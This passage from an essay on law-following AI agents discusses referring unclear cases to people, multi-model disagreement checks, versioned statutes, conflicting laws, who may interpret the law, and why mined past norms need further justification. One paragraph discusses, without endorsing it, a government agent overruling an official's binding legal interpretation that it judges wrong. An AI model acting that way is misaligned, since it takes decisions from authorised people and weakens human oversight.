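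Unclear cases are difficult to recognise. Once someone has recorded consentConsumer(17), the formal rules treat the case like any other, and Fuller's truck satisfies vehicle(X) just as a car does. The agent therefore has to check whether a case is unclear before it turns events into facts. The Australian copyright coders used an asterisk to mark atoms that required human judgement, and a program could refer every case that depends on a marked atom to a person.

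Another option is to ask several models and refer the cases on which they disagree to employees. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 complaints a day that are ready to close, and each of five models independently has a 5% chance of dissenting. Employees will receive about 226 complaints a day if one dissent is enough for a referral, or about 23 if at least two are required. Similar models may all make the same mistake, so employees should also check some of the cases on which all five agree.

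The person who decides also needs the authority to do so. A supplier's employee can ask the consumer what she meant, but can't settle what the Code means by "consent", and the employer may prefer to close the complaint. A dispute about what the clause means should go to someone independent, such as the ombudsman, the regulator or a court.

For most agents, this division of work is still safer than relying entirely on code or on a model's reading. An unnecessary referral takes an employee only a few minutes. An agent will rely almost entirely on code where almost every case is clear, as in simple tax calculations. If almost every case depends on what is reasonable, the agent will do little more than prepare files for a person.

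### Which law, and whose?

An extracted rule can become outdated when a legislature amends the statute it came from. An agent that looks up the current text avoids this problem but can wrongly apply today's wording to a complaint that still falls under last year's. Each rule therefore needs a link to its source and the dates it was in force.

Even the current text may be impossible to follow. Chaudhri and colleagues cite a Utah statute that the state's supreme court declared "entirely inoperable" in 1995 because its commands were irreconcilable. Under a canon that He and colleagues describe for such cases, neither of two contradictory provisions has effect if legislators adopted them together. Similarly, in Defeasible Deontic Logic, two opposing rules block each other if neither has priority. If a coder adds a priority to make the program give an answer, the coder, rather than the legislature,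 has chosen which rule prevails.

Laws from different places can conflict too. Suppose an Australian consumer complains to an agent that runs on a server in Ireland and uses an American company's model. Kolt and colleagues list the locations of the server, developer, deployer, user and affected people as possible grounds for choosing the applicable law, and note that someone must have the authority to choose. An owner who could choose freely would have an incentive to pick the most lenient law. The agent could instead apply established legal principles for such conflicts, using location data and any contract that specifies which law governs.

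Legal authority can also be too concentrated. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single US district judge changing the interpretation that every law-following agent uses. An eccentric or mistaken ruling would then spread much further than it would among human officials. They suggest sending such disputes over interpretation first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

They leave open what a government agent should do when the president adopts a legal interpretation that binds the executive branch but that the agent considers wrong. An agent that always defers can't prevent the abuses that worry them, but if it doesn't always defer, a machine will sometimes overrule an official who is legally authorised to interpret the law.

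Software projects have less formal authorities, but an agent still has to identify them. The invented context file for the invoicing program lets a maintainer waive the rule that requires a changelog entry. If a maintainer comments "No entry needed here" on one change, that exercises the power, and the agent may omit the entry for that change only. The same comment from an ordinary contributor has no effect. An agent that looked only at accepted changes might find ten without entries and conclude that the project had abandoned the rule, when a maintainer had waived it separately for each change.

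### Why past practice is not enough

A norm mined from past behaviour describes what a community expected. Suppose that reviewers in a project have always demanded tests from newcomers and excused established developers. A good mining program would report that norm, with plenty of evidence. But an agent reviewing code should not necessarily treat newcomers more harshly, because the reviewers may have had a good reason for the difference or may just have trusted their friends.

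The agent needs a further reason to justify following the norm. The maintainers may still want it and have the authority to impose it. Other people may rely on it, as users rely on changelog entries, or the agent's owner may have agreed to the project's rules. None of these follows from how often people obeyed the norm or punished a breach. However many old reviews support the practice, a maintainer can end it immediately by saying that the project will now treat everyone alike.

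A court's past decision can bind later courts because the legal system has a rule that gives past decisions this force. A reviewer's old comments have no such force unless the project has decided that they should.

Agents that enforce mined norms can also distort the evidence for them. If an agent learns from old reviews that newcomers must include tests, it will request tests from newcomers, and its requests will become part of the project's records. The next mining program will find more evidence for the norm even if no person has enforced it in years. People who mine norms should therefore exclude agents' reviews, or at least count them separately, and ask the maintainers whether they still want the norm before an agent enforces it.
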